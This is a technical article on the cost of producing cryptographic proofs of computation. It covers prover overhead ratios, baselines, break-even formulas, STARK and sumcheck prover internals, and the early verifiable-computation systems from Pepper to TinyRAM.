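# Prover overhead and the practical cost of verifiable computation

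## What it means to prove a computation, and how the cost is counted

Verifiable computation is the part of cryptography that lets one computer check another's work without repeating it. A client with a weak machine sends a program and an input to a stronger machine that it has no reason to trust. The stronger machine returns an output and a proof, which is a string of data that the client can test. The test passes if the output is right and almost certainly fails if it is wrong, whether the error came from a broken chip, a software fault or an operator who skipped some of the work.

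*Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg's survey of the first working proof systems, describes other ways to gain confidence in a result from someone else's machine and the assumption behind each. Running the job on several machines helps only if they fail independently, which is doubtful when a cloud provider buys thousands of identical machines. Rechecking a small sample of results catches only frequent errors. Using trusted hardware means assuming that the hardware can be trusted. A proof needs very few assumptions about what might go wrong, but producing one takes far more work than the computation itself.

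### The terms, on one matrix product

Suppose the client wants the product C of two 128 × 128 matrices of whole numbers, A and B. The schoolbook method takes 128³, or about 2.1 million, multiplications. The machine that does the multiplication and then has to convince the client that C is correct is called the prover. The client, who checks the prover's claim, is called the verifier.

Matrix multiplication has a quick test, known as Freivalds' check. The verifier waits until it has received C, then picks a random column r of 128 numbers, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. If C is AB, the two columns agree. The test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3 × 128² = 49,152 multiplications, about 43 times fewer than the full product. The wait is necessary because a prover that knew r in advance could build a wrong C that passes.

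The probability that a wrong C passes the check is easiest to calculate in a finite field, which here means the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, added and multiplied modulo p. (Proof systems also use larger fields built from these, called extensions.) If p is larger than any entry of the product and C is wrong, then AB − C has a row with at least one nonzero entry. That row times r is zero for exactly one in p of the possible choices of r, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. The probability that the verifier accepts a false statement is called the soundness error. With a 31-bit prime it is about one in two billion, and four independent repetitions reduce it to about 2^-124. Cryptographers call an error of about 2^-100 "100 bits of security."

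Freivalds' check requires no extra work from the prover, but few programs have a shortcut like it. The verifier must also read all of C and, in a long chain of matrix products with other steps in between, every intermediate matrix as well. A succinct argument removes these limits. It is a proof much shorter than the computation, and no prover with limited computing power can forge one except with negligible probability. The word "argument" refers to this limit on the prover's power. Thaler's *Verifiable Computing* contrasts arguments with interactive proofs, whose soundness holds against a prover of any power. Both must also be complete, meaning that an honest prover can always convince the verifier.

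Such a proof is usually called a SNARK, short for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means that the prover and verifier need not exchange messages. The prover takes its random challenges from a hash function, whose output it cannot control, instead of waiting for the verifier to send them (Gunton and Hagopian, 2026, *EPF Study Group #3*).

In a general protocol the soundness error depends on the size of the computation as well as on the field. Wahby, Ji and colleagues, in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, give a formula for one interactive proof. For a circuit of additions and multiplications with d layers of W gates each, and W outputs, the error is below

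(log₂ W + 6d · log₂ W) / |F|,

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The matrix product fits into 8 layers, one of multiplications and seven of additions, each with at most 2²¹ gates. The numerator is then 21 + 6 × 8 × 21 = 1,029, or about 2¹⁰. Over a 31-bit field the error would be about 2^-21, one in two million, which is far too weak against a prover that can try again and again. Over a field of 2^124 elements it is about 2^-114. Systems that compute in small fields for speed therefore draw their random challenges from a large extension. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a prover for language models, does this with a 31-bit prime and an extension of about 2^124 elements, and reports a soundness error of 2^-103 for the proof as a whole.

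A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. Suppose B holds the secret weights of a neural network and the prover announces only the largest entry of C. A zero-knowledge proof shows that this entry is correct and reveals nothing else about B. Short proofs are not automatically zero-knowledge. Sable's lack this property, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would leak enough to reconstruct every weight in the model.

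A valid proof does not show that the program was the right one to run. If a bug makes the output wrong, the proof still certifies that the program produced that output.

### The overhead ratio

Prover overhead is the cost of producing a proof of a computation divided by the cost of running the same computation without one. In 2017, Wahby and colleagues reported that it was typically 10⁷ or more, even for the best general-purpose protocols. In late 2026, Solberg reported an overhead of 41 to 50 for a language model with 32 billion parameters. Much of that gap reflects progress, which later sections trace. But the two figures also involve different computations and baselines, and the baseline alone can change the ratio more than tenfold.

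A prover's overhead depends on which ordinary computation it is compared with. Walfish and Blumberg timed a matrix product at 3.5 milliseconds with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and at 103 milliseconds with a library that keeps full precision. If a prover needed 1,000 seconds for this product, its overhead would be a factor of about 286,000 against the faster routine and about 9,700 against the slower one. The slower routine is a fair baseline for a client that needs every digit, but it understates the overhead for other clients.

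For language models, the overhead depends on which serving engine (the program that runs a model for its users) is the baseline. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove a run of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) through the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg's own engine runs the exact integer version of the model that the proof refers to and processes the same tokens in 1.86 seconds, so the overhead is a factor of 50. SGLang, a production engine, runs an 8-bit floating-point version in a little over a second, so the overhead is a factor of about 90.

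A slow baseline can also make a prover's overhead look low. Solberg reports an overhead of only 17 for a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The proof takes 84.7 seconds, hardly less than for the first model, but the engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token. The overhead is 41 when measured against only the 2.06 seconds needed to read the prompt.

Researchers who compare several provers need one baseline for all of them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, use the unmodified model in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, in 16-bit arithmetic on the same graphics processor (GPU). Against that baseline, they measured a slowdown of 249 to 341 times for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model under an older prover, zkLLM. They also warn against comparing published overheads directly, because they were measured with different hardware, fields, security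 levels and input lengths. For anyone deciding whether to deploy proofs, the sensible baseline is whatever they would run otherwise. A company that sells access to a model would run a production engine, so 90 is a better guide to Sable's overhead than 50.

### Time, work and money

The overhead ratio also depends on how its numerator, the proving time, is measured. Suppose the 1,000 seconds of proving in the matrix example divide evenly over 100 processors. The client then waits 10 seconds, and the overhead against the 103-millisecond routine, measured by elapsed time, falls from 9,700 to 97. The total work is still 1,000 processor-seconds. Elapsed time is the right measure when an answer is useless without its proof, while total machine time shows how much hardware a proof requirement would tie up.

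Money is a third measure. Solberg puts the cost of the 92.5-second proof at 6.4 cents, with the GPU rented at 2.50 dollars an hour. The plain run on the same GPU would cost about 0.13 cents. The price ratio equals the time ratio when both jobs use the same machine, but proofs often need a bigger one. Xia and colleagues tried to prove one fine-tuning step (a small update to a trained model) for a 13-billion-parameter model, but the proof did not fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. On an 80-gigabyte GPU it took 327 seconds.

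Most systems also require one-time work, which reported proving times usually leave out. Solberg excludes about 24 minutes of compilation for each machine and the time to commit to the weights, which means computing a short value that fixes them for all later proofs. For FlashProve, a prover from the AI company Anthropic, the commitment takes 2,324 seconds, while a batch of 24 proofs takes 223 seconds. The commitment roughly doubles the time per batch when spread over ten batches, but adds only about 1% over a thousand. Xia and colleagues found setup times of 295 to 460 seconds for another prover, DeepProve, which took 270 seconds to produce a proof for a short input.

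Proving several runs together, called batching, lowers the cost of each run because the runs share part of the work. Sable takes 2.74 times as long to prove four sequences as to prove one, so the cost per sequence drops from 6.4 to 4.4 cents. FlashProve appears to gain more. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a different way of checking a model's output, cites 58.8 seconds for a single FlashProve proof of one token after a 1,024-token prompt. In the batch of 24, the time averages 9.3 seconds per proof. The two figures may come from different versions of the software, so the sixfold gain is approximate. Batching also makes every client wait for the whole batch, which takes 223 seconds in this case.

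Batching also speeds up plain computation, sometimes more than it speeds up proving. Solberg's engine generates 27.5 tokens a second for a single request and 428.5 for 32 requests at once. Comparing a batched prover with a server that handles one request at a time can therefore understate the overhead by a large factor.

### When checking beats rerunning

So far the costs have been the prover's. A client that considers sending its work elsewhere has a simpler question: is checking cheaper than doing the job itself? Let S be the client's one-time setup cost, V the cost of checking one run, and E the cost of executing the run locally. Over n runs the client spends S + nV with proofs and nE without. Proofs therefore pay once

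n > S / (E − V),

and if V is at least as large as E they never pay, however many runs there are.

Walfish and Blumberg estimated the break-even point for multiplying 128 × 128 matrices, partly by extrapolation. With Ginger, an early research system, each check took 14 milliseconds, which saves the client 89 milliseconds against the full-precision baseline of 103. Setup took about a day of processor time, roughly 87,000 seconds, so the client breaks even after about 980,000 products. TinyRAM, which could handle far more general programs, took 10 milliseconds per check but about nine months for setup, so the client breaks even after 265 million products.

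If E is instead the time taken by the floating-point routine, 3.5 milliseconds, then E − V is negative for every system in the survey, because the fastest check takes about 10 milliseconds. None of them ever saves time over local execution. Walfish and Blumberg remark that the papers reporting a check faster than local execution had used very slow local baselines. Larger matrices favour proofs, since checking time grows with the square of the matrix's width and multiplication time with the cube. If that scaling held exactly, the fastest check would take as long as local multiplication at a width of about 370, before counting setup.

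With current systems, an auditor who has the model's weights and a suitable GPU can get the answer sooner by rerunning the model than by checking a proof. Checking Sable's 4,096-token proof takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core, while rerunning the model takes 1.86 seconds on a GPU.

The formula also treats the prover's work as free. Wahby and colleagues object that the field's break-even claims had generally done the same, and that outsourcing makes sense only if setup, checking and proving together cost less than not outsourcing. If h is the prover overhead and c is the price of the prover's computing relative to the client's, each run costs V + chE, which is less than E only if ch is below 1 − V/E. The prover's computing therefore has to be more than 50 times cheaper than the client's if the overhead is 50, and more than ten million times cheaper if it is 10⁷. Wahby and colleagues did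 find a narrow setting that meets this condition, in which a slow chip from a trusted factory checks a fast chip from an untrusted one.

### Why anyone pays a large overhead

Since saved machine time rarely covers the bill, the case for proofs usually rests on something else.

Many verifiers can share a single proof. If k parties would each rerun the computation, their total work is kE. Making one proof takes hE and having all k parties check it takes kV, so sharing a proof takes less work once k exceeds h / (1 − V/E). With an overhead of 1,000 and a check that takes a tenth of the work of a rerun, the threshold is about 1,111 verifiers. Public blockchains are the main example. On Ethereum, every validating computer now re-executes every transaction, and Gunton and Hagopian describe a plan to have each one instead check a proof of about 300 kilobytes in under a tenth of a second.

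Sometimes the verifier cannot rerun the computation at all, because its device is too weak or the input sits in a remote database too large to download. In that case, V does not have to be smaller than E for the proof to be useful, since the verifier's alternatives are to rent a bigger machine or trust someone else.

If the inputs are confidential, or a model's weights are a trade secret, an outsider cannot repeat the run even with unlimited computing power. The proof must then be zero-knowledge, which rules out Sable in its present form and leaves systems such as FlashProve, which hides the weights.

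Finally, errors may be very expensive. Walfish and Blumberg mention satellites, whose operators care much more about correctness than about processor time. If a proof costs 6.4 cents and one result in a million would otherwise be wrong and go unnoticed, the proof is worth buying when a wrong result does more than 64,000 dollars of damage. If one result in a thousand would be wrong, the threshold falls to 64 dollars.

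## Where the prover's extra work comes from

To prove a run of a program, the prover records every intermediate value, rewrites the program's rules as equations about those values, and convinces the verifier that the equations hold without sending all the values. Running the program is the smallest part of this work. This section illustrates the extra work with a program that takes 2²⁰ (about a million) steps and finishes in about a millisecond on one core of an ordinary processor.

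This example uses a STARK prover, whose proofs rely on hash functions. *Fast STARK Proving*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the stages of such a prover and the work each one requires. Provers that use elliptic curves or the sumcheck protocol start the same way but differ in how they commit to data and check equations.

### Recording every step

The prover runs the program and records each step as a row in a table called the execution trace. Each column holds one kind of value, such as the program counter, a register or a flag for the current instruction. A zkVM, a proof system for a processor's whole instruction set, typically needs 50 to 100 columns. With 100 columns of 4-byte numbers, the example's trace takes 2²⁰ × 100 × 4 bytes, or about 420 megabytes.

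In measurements, trace generation takes a larger share of proving time than the textbook chapter suggests. According to the chapter, this stage should rarely dominate, because the trace grows in proportion to the number of steps and each entry takes little work. *ZK-Tracer* (Cui, Wen et al., 2026) found that it took 20 to 30% of the proving time in an early version of SP1, a widely used zkVM. SP1 interprets the program in software, which is 10 to 100 times slower than running it directly. It also writes several table entries for each instruction and later reads the whole table back to compute more columns. If the later stages became ten times faster, trace generation would take 71 to 81% of the proving time.

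### Writing the rules as equations

The next step, arithmetization, turns the program's rules into equations that every row must satisfy. Imagine a processor that can only add and multiply. Each row holds two inputs a and b, a result c, and a flag s that is 1 for addition and 0 for multiplication. The equation

s(c − a − b) + (1 − s)(c − ab) = 0

holds exactly when the processor did the step correctly, and s(1 − s) = 0 forces the flag to be 0 or 1. Evaluating the equations takes time proportional to the number of rows. A real processor has dozens of instructions, and if they all share one table, each row needs columns for instructions that it does not use. SP1 and RISC Zero, another zkVM, reduce this waste by giving arithmetic and other special operations their own tables.

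The bigger difficulty is that the equations use arithmetic modulo a prime, while processors use 32-bit or 64-bit words. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) lists the operations a zkVM must rebuild from field arithmetic: wraparound on overflow, signed numbers, range limits and all bitwise operations.

A processor computes the XOR of two 32-bit words in one native instruction. For single bits, a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, so the prover can split both words into bits. Even in a field large enough to hold a 32-bit number, this takes 64 extra columns and 67 equations, of which 64 force each entry to be 0 or 1, two put the words back together, and one gives the result.

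A lookup table usually takes the prover less work. The prover splits the words into bytes and uses a fixed table of 65,536 rows that lists every pair of bytes with its XOR. Four lookups then prove the whole instruction. Solberg uses such tables in a circuit for the hash function BLAKE3. The function's basic mixing step takes 14 native operations: six additions, four XORs and four rotations. The circuit proves this step with 80 columns, 32 equations and 16 lookups. The lookups handle the four XORs byte by byte, and the equations handle the additions and their carries. The 80 columns amount to about six recorded values per native operation, in a circuit designed by hand for this one function.

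Comparisons are awkward because numbers modulo p have no order. For example, −1 and p − 1 are the same element. To prove that a < b for two 32-bit numbers, the prover can show that b − a − 1 lies between 0 and 2³² − 1 by splitting it into four bytes and looking up each one. This requires a prime well above 2³³; in smaller fields the prover must compare the numbers piece by piece. CMT, one of the early systems that Walfish and Blumberg surveyed, could not handle comparisons.

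Designers cannot safely save work by leaving out some of these checks. OpenVM, another zkVM, splits certain 12-bit constants into a low byte and a high part that should stay below 16, but its designers forgot to check that limit. Wen and colleagues showed that a dishonest prover could therefore replace the constant 4,095 with 8,191 and still satisfy every equation.

### Memory and lookups

These equations relate a row only to itself and the next row, so none of them can compare a number the program stores at step 47 with the value it loads at step 3,912. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), which covers proof systems for Ethereum's virtual machine, describes a common remedy. The prover copies every memory access into a separate table with its address, value and time, and makes a second copy sorted by address. In the sorted copy, each load sits directly below the access whose value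 it should return. The prover must also show that the tables contain exactly the accesses in the main trace.

Lookups and memory checks both reduce to comparing lists. A lookup argument proves that every value in one list appears in another. The method called LogUp checks the equation

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m_v/(Z − v)

at a random Z, where the aᵢ are the values the program looked up, v runs over the table, and m_v is the number of times the program used entry v. If the program looked up 7, 7 and 9, both sides equal 2/(Z − 7) + 1/(Z − 9). If it looked up a value outside the table, the left side has a term that no term on the right can match, and the sums agree only for a few unlucky choices of Z.

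The equations can use multiplication but not division, so the prover computes each reciprocal, stores it in a new column and uses multiplication to prove that it is correct. Another column keeps the running total. A zkVM with three such checks needs about six extra columns, according to the textbook chapter. These add more overhead than six ordinary columns would, because their entries depend on Z, which comes from a larger extension field, and each may take as much space as four ordinary entries. The prover also has to commit to the main trace before it learns Z, since it could otherwise choose false values that balance. It therefore needs a second pass over the data.

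Operations differ so much in how hard they are to prove that a program's running time is a poor guide to its proving time. In *Unaligned Incentives*, Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues (2025) exploited this in rollups, which are services that process Ethereum transactions in batches and publish a proof for each batch. They designed transactions that had low fees but took a great deal of computation to prove. These could make a batch take about 94 times as long to reach final confirmation.

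### Extending the columns

The verifier checks only a few random rows, so a prover that cheated in one row out of a million would almost certainly go undetected. To prevent this, the prover extends each column with an error-correcting code that spreads any change over most of the column. Suppose a column has two entries, 3 and 5. They lie on a straight line whose next two points are 7 and 9, so the extended column is 3, 5, 7, 9. If the prover changes the 5 to a 6, the extended column becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, which differs from the original in three of the four entries.

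A column with n entries defines a polynomial of degree below n. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than n points, so if the prover evaluates each at 2n points, more than half of the values differ. This encoding is a Reed–Solomon code, and 2 is its blow-up factor.

Computing the new values one at a time would take about n² multiplications, or a trillion for each column of the example. The number-theoretic transform (NTT), a version of the fast Fourier transform for finite fields, is much faster. It converts between a polynomial's coefficients and its values at n specially chosen points in log₂ n rounds. In each round, the prover groups the n numbers into pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with a + ωb and a − ωb, where ω is a known constant. This calculation, called a butterfly, takes one multiplication, one addition and one subtraction.

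A transform of n points takes n/2 butterflies in each of log₂ n rounds (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *ZKProphet*), or about 10.5 million for n = 2²⁰. The prover needs one transform to convert a column to coefficients and another to evaluate those coefficients at n new points, so each column takes 21 million butterflies and the whole trace takes 2.1 billion.

### Committing to the columns

The prover now has 2²¹ rows of 100 numbers, or 839 megabytes. It must commit to all of them before it learns which rows the verifier will check. It hashes each row, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one 32-byte value is left. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last value is its root. Changing any entry would change the root, so the root serves as the commitment. To open a single row later, the prover sends the row and the 21 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. The amount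 of hashing grows in proportion to the size of the table.

### Checking the equations at random points

Since each column is now a polynomial, each equation between columns is an equation between polynomials. If an equation holds in every row, its left side is zero at all n row positions, so the simplest polynomial with those zeros divides it exactly. An error in even one row leaves a remainder. The prover combines all the equations into one with random weights and carries out the division. The verifier then picks a random point outside the table, asks for the value of every column there, and checks that the combined equation holds at that point.

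The prover still has to show that these values match the committed columns. It merges the columns into one, again with random weights, then repeatedly folds that column in half, committing to each result, until only a few numbers remain. The verifier checks the folds at random positions. This protocol is called FRI. The lengths 2²¹, 2²⁰, 2¹⁹ and so on add up to less than 2²², and the prover folds only one merged column, so folding takes much less work than the earlier transforms on 100 columns.

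Opening the positions takes the prover even less work, though it largely determines the length of the proof. Solberg's prover opens 153 positions. In the example, 153 rows of 400 bytes, each with 672 bytes of neighbouring hashes, would take 164 kilobytes.

The degree of the equations affects all of this work. An equation that contains x⁸ produces a polynomial about eight times as long as a column, and the standard method then needs a blow-up factor of 8 for every column. The prover can instead add three columns for x², x⁴ and x⁸ and use only equations of degree two, which lowers the blow-up factor to 2. In the example, the prover then commits to 103 × 2 = 206 numbers per step instead of 100 × 8 = 800. This is one reason zkVM traces have so many columns.

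### The sumcheck alternative

Many newer provers use the sumcheck protocol to prove that the equations hold. They give each row's equation a random weight and prove that the weighted sum over all rows is zero. The protocol works for any sum, so a table of four numbers is enough to illustrate it.

Let f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,0) = 4 and f(1,1) = 1. The prover claims that the sum is 9. It first sends the two half-sums, 4 for the entries with first coordinate 0 and 5 for the others, and the verifier checks that 4 + 5 = 9. The verifier then picks a random number, say 3, and both parties extend the line through the half-sums to that point, which gives 4 + 3 × (5 − 4) = 7. The prover does the same with each pair of entries that differ only in the first coordinate and gets a table of two numbers, 3 + 3 × (4 − 3) = 6 and 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. Their sum is also 7. After one more round, a single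 number is left, and the verifier checks it against the prover's commitment to the original table.

A false claim about the total becomes a false claim about a smaller table unless the verifier picks an unlucky number. The table halves in size each round, so the prover's total work is at most about twice that of the first round and grows linearly with n.

### The overhead in the example

The overhead of the 2²⁰-step program now follows from a few assumptions:

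- The processor runs at 3 gigahertz and takes an average of three cycles per step, so the program finishes in 1.05 milliseconds.
- A butterfly takes four cycles. The textbook chapter gives 3 to 4 cycles for one multiplication modulo a 31-bit prime.
- The prover hashes one gigabyte per second, or one byte every three cycles.
- The original entries make up half of each stretched column, and no equation has a degree above two.

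| Work | Growth with n steps | Amount in the example | Cycles per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program | n | 1.05 million steps | 3 |
| Extending the columns | n log n | 2.1 billion butterflies | 8,000 |
| Hashing the rows | n | 839 megabytes | 2,400 |
| Hashing the rest of the tree | n | 134 megabytes | 384 |

Extending and hashing take 10,784 cycles per step, or 3.8 seconds in total, so the overhead is about 3,600. With w columns instead of 100, the same assumptions give

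overhead ≈ [w(4 log₂ n + 24) + 384] / 3.

Halving the number of columns in the table nearly halves the overhead. Making the program a thousand times longer raises it by only about 37%, because the transforms' work per step grows with the logarithm of the program's length.

The estimate leaves out trace generation, lookup columns, the equations and the folding. Some provers also compute all 2²¹ values of each column at new points instead of keeping the original entries, which takes 3.25 billion butterflies and raises the overhead to about 5,000. But modern processors can multiply up to 16 small numbers with one instruction. If that made the butterflies ten times faster, the overhead would fall to about 1,200.

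It would also change which operation takes the most time. Transforms take 74% of the proving time in the first version of the estimate and 22% in the faster one, where hashing takes most of the time. Published measurements vary just as widely. Verma and colleagues found that transforms took up to 91% of the time in an elliptic-curve prover whose other main operation already ran very fast on a GPU. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) reports that Merkle trees took 49 to 66% of each proof step on three machines without GPU acceleration.

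### Commitments on elliptic curves

Some provers commit with elliptic curves instead of hashes. They start from a fixed list of points Pᵢ on the curve and commit to the numbers kᵢ by computing the sum of all kᵢPᵢ, which is a single point. This operation, called multi-scalar multiplication, traditionally took about 70% of the proving time in such systems, according to Verma and colleagues.

The usual method, Pippenger's algorithm, cuts each kᵢ into short pieces and sorts the points into buckets by the value of the piece. The prover adds up the points in each bucket before multiplying, which replaces most multiplications with additions. With 256-bit numbers and 16-bit pieces, each point takes part in 16 additions. Adding two points takes roughly ten multiplications of large numbers. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that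 one such multiplication modulo a 254-bit prime took 32 multiply-adds, 16 additions and an overflow check, or about 50 instructions in all. Committing to one number therefore takes about 16 × 10 × 50 = 8,000 machine instructions.

In the hash-based example, each number in the trace required 20 butterflies and 8 bytes of hashing, or about 100 cycles. The gap is smaller for small numbers, because a number below 2¹⁶ has only one nonzero piece and takes about 500 instructions. Developers accept the extra work mainly because the proofs can be tiny. Groth16, the elliptic-curve system that Verma and colleagues studied, produces proofs of less than 200 bytes that take under a millisecond to check.

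### Why linear-time provers are still slow

Sumcheck removes the logarithmic factor from the work of checking equations, but the work per row is still large. Suppose the prover has three columns of n rows and must prove the sum, over all rows, of the product of their entries. In each round it goes through the remaining rows in pairs, handling about n pairs over all rounds. For each pair, it computes the product at four points, which takes eight multiplications, and folds the three columns, which takes three more. This adds up to about 11n multiplications.

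Most of the prover's multiplications involve random challenges from an extension field. With Solberg's extension, multiplying two elements the ordinary way takes 16 multiplications in the small field, so the prover performs up to 176n small multiplications to check a sum that takes 2n to compute. Solberg does the first round in the small field, which would reduce the count to about 98n here. A real prover checks many such products and must also extend and hash the columns to commit to them.

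The rounds also have to happen in order, because each one needs a random number produced after the previous round. Solberg measured 512 milliseconds of sumcheck work for one layer of a 64-layer language model. About 630 large rounds took 400 of those milliseconds, and some 4,600 tiny ones took 80, even though they did very little arithmetic. A GPU cannot use most of its parallel hardware on a table with only a few entries left.

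The overhead is much lower when the computation is regular enough for the prover to avoid most commitments. Walfish and Blumberg report that, for certain computations made of many similar parallel parts, Thaler's prover does only 10 to 100 times as much work as local execution, depending on the baseline. It uses no cryptographic operations, and the verifier works back from the output to the input without any commitment to the values in between. Proofs of this kind add especially little work for matrix products, so the overhead for language models can be far lower than in the example.

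### When memory runs out

Moving data can take longer than calculating with it. The textbook chapter puts a read from a processor's fastest cache at about 4 cycles and a read from main memory at 100 to 300. A transform on 2²⁰ four-byte entries pairs numbers up to two megabytes apart, but the fastest cache holds only 32 to 64 kilobytes. Provers avoid most of the delay by arranging the column as a 1,024 by 1,024 grid and doing short transforms on four-kilobyte rows, rearranging the grid once in between. The example's four cycles per butterfly are realistic only with a layout like this.

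GPUs have a similar problem when a proof doesn't fit in their memory. Carolino and colleagues ran an elliptic-curve prover on GPUs with 16 and 24 gigabytes and found that the time rose so steeply once the memory was full that a well-configured system without a GPU could be faster. They want to prove computations with more than 2²⁸ equations. A multi-scalar multiplication with 2²⁸ terms needs about 26 gigabytes for its inputs alone, at 64 bytes per point and 32 bytes per number.

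*Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025) points out that many provers keep the whole trace in memory, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the example program ran for one second instead of one millisecond, it would take about 2³⁰ steps. The proof would take an hour and a half on one core, or under a minute and a half if the work divided evenly over 64 cores, but the stretched columns would fill 859 gigabytes however many cores were used. Small fields also limit the length of a column. With the prime that Solberg uses, a stretched column can have at most 2²⁴ entries, so the prover would have to split this program into at least 128 pieces.

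Instead of storing the trace, a prover can recompute it whenever a stage needs it. The trace of Solberg's language model takes several terabytes for a text of 16,384 tokens. The prover keeps only the values that pass from one layer to the next and rebuilds the rest of each layer three times, once to commit to it, once to check its equations and once to open the random positions. Rebuilding a layer once takes about 42 milliseconds for a text of 4,096 tokens. Over 64 layers, the second and third rebuilds add about 5.4 seconds to a proof of 92.5 seconds. Even with recomputation, a proof for eight texts of this length at once did not fit on a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory.

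## What the first working systems cost

By the early 1990s, complexity theorists knew that a weak computer could check the work of a much stronger one. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy imagined one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers," a line that Walfish and Blumberg quote at the start of their survey. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which dates from the same period, and its later refinements showed that a verifier needs to read only three randomly chosen bits of a suitably encoded proof. But nobody could produce such proofs in practice, and the earliest interactive proofs took the prover exponential time.

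One of the simplest PCPs illustrates the problem. Suppose a computation has n intermediate values, all from a 31-bit field. The proof includes a table with one entry for every possible list of n coefficients, and each entry is the sum of the n values weighted by those coefficients. The verifier can check the whole computation by reading a few entries from this table and from a second one built on products of pairs of values. But with only ten values, the first table has 2^310 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

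Estimates of how long a direct implementation would have taken vary enormously. *Toward practical argument systems for verifiable computation* (Setty) estimates thousands of years of processor time for simple computations. *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation* (Vu, Setty and colleagues) estimates hundreds of trillions of years for verifying matrix multiplication. Systems built between 2011 and 2015 can check the product of two 128 × 128 matrices in 10 to 36 milliseconds. If the matrix multiplication estimate assumed a similar size, the verifier's work fell by a factor of at least 10²³. *A wishlist for verifiable computation* (Walfish) puts the reduction at about 20 orders of magnitude.

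### The ideas that removed the largest costs

In 2007, Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky showed that the prover never has to write out the table. It can commit to the rule that generates the entries and compute only those the verifier requests. The verifier still has a lot of work to do, because naming one position in a table of 2^(31n) entries takes 31n bits, which makes each query as long as the full list of intermediate values. The verifier has to prepare these queries in a setup phase, which is worthwhile only if it can use them for many runs.

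Setty, Blumberg and Walfish proposed turning this theory into a working system in 2011. Their first system, Pepper (2012), made the problem smaller by describing computations as equations over a finite field instead of networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more than a thousand such gates but only one equation. Ginger (2012) added a compiler, so programmers no longer had to write the equations by hand, and let the prover supply helper values so that comparisons took fewer equations.

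Zaatar (2013) removed prover work that grew with the square of the computation's length. The general form of the proof had covered the product of every pair of values, so n values meant n² products. Pepper and Ginger avoided this only with encodings tailored to particular computations. Zaatar used an encoding by Gennaro, Gentry, Parno and Raykova that reduces all the equations to one polynomial division. According to Setty, this cut the prover's work for T steps from order T² to order T log T. For a million steps, that is about 50,000 times less work, ignoring constant factors.

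Other researchers used no cryptography. They started from a 2008 interactive proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which works backwards through a circuit one layer at a time and uses the sumcheck protocol at each layer. CMT (2012), named after Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, reduced the prover's work on a layer of G gates to the order of G log G. Thaler (2013) removed the logarithmic factor for very regular circuits. Allspice (2013), by Vu and colleagues, ran two to three times faster than CMT and could handle less regular circuits if the verifier spread its setup work over a batch of runs. Its compiler estimated how much computation each program would need and switched to Zaatar when that needed less.

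Pinocchio (2013), by Parno and colleagues, removed the need to repeat the setup. Zaatar's verifier has to prepare new queries for every batch, because a prover that has seen the old ones could cheat. Pinocchio encrypts the queries, and the prover answers them without learning which positions they refer to, so one setup works for all future runs of the program. The same cryptography makes the proofs non-interactive and zero-knowledge, but the prover and the setup both take somewhat more work.

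TinyRAM (2013 and 2014), by Ben-Sasson and colleagues, removed the need for a separate setup for each program. In the 2014 version, a single setup covers every program that runs for the same number of steps. The circuit contains one copy of a simple processor for every step, an idea that modern zkVMs share. TinyRAM's circuits were orders of magnitude larger than Pinocchio's for the same program.

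### One comparison on one machine

Walfish and Blumberg compared these systems on multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices of 64-bit numbers and on PAM clustering, which groups data points around representative members. The clustering task used 20 points of 128 coordinates each. Their research group re-implemented every system and ran each on the same type of 2.7-gigahertz server with 32 gigabytes of memory. The group had built several of the systems, but its results essentially matched the published ones. The numbers for TinyRAM are extrapolations because it could not run tasks this large.

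The survey charts prover overhead, the ratio of each prover's work to that of ordinary C code, on a scale that runs up to 10¹³. From the chart, Wahby, Howald and colleagues put the overhead at 10⁵ at least and usually more than 10⁷ in *Verifiable ASICs*. The C program takes 3.5 milliseconds, so an overhead of 10⁵ means about six minutes of proving and 10⁷ means almost ten hours. These figures leave out Thaler's prover, which has an overhead of 10 to 100. Most of the other systems did at least 100,000 times as much work as Thaler's prover on the matrix product.

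Thaler's method, CMT and Allspice could not handle the clustering task. The next table shows what each system could prove and how much computation the verifier needed to check a matrix product. Its last column gives the break-even point against the full-precision baseline of 103 milliseconds.

| System | Programs it could handle | Time per check | Products to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler | Regular, parallel circuits | 12 ms | 1 |
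| CMT | Regular, parallel circuits without comparisons | 36 ms | 1 |
| Allspice | Somewhat less regular circuits | 35 ms | Orders of magnitude fewer than Zaatar |
| Zaatar | Programs with fixed loop limits and no stored state | 26 ms | Thousands |
| Pinocchio | Much the same as Zaatar | 10 ms | More than 6,000 |
| Ginger | Straight-line programs with repeated structure | 14 ms | 980,000 |
| TinyRAM | Any C program, for very short runs | 10 ms | 265 million |

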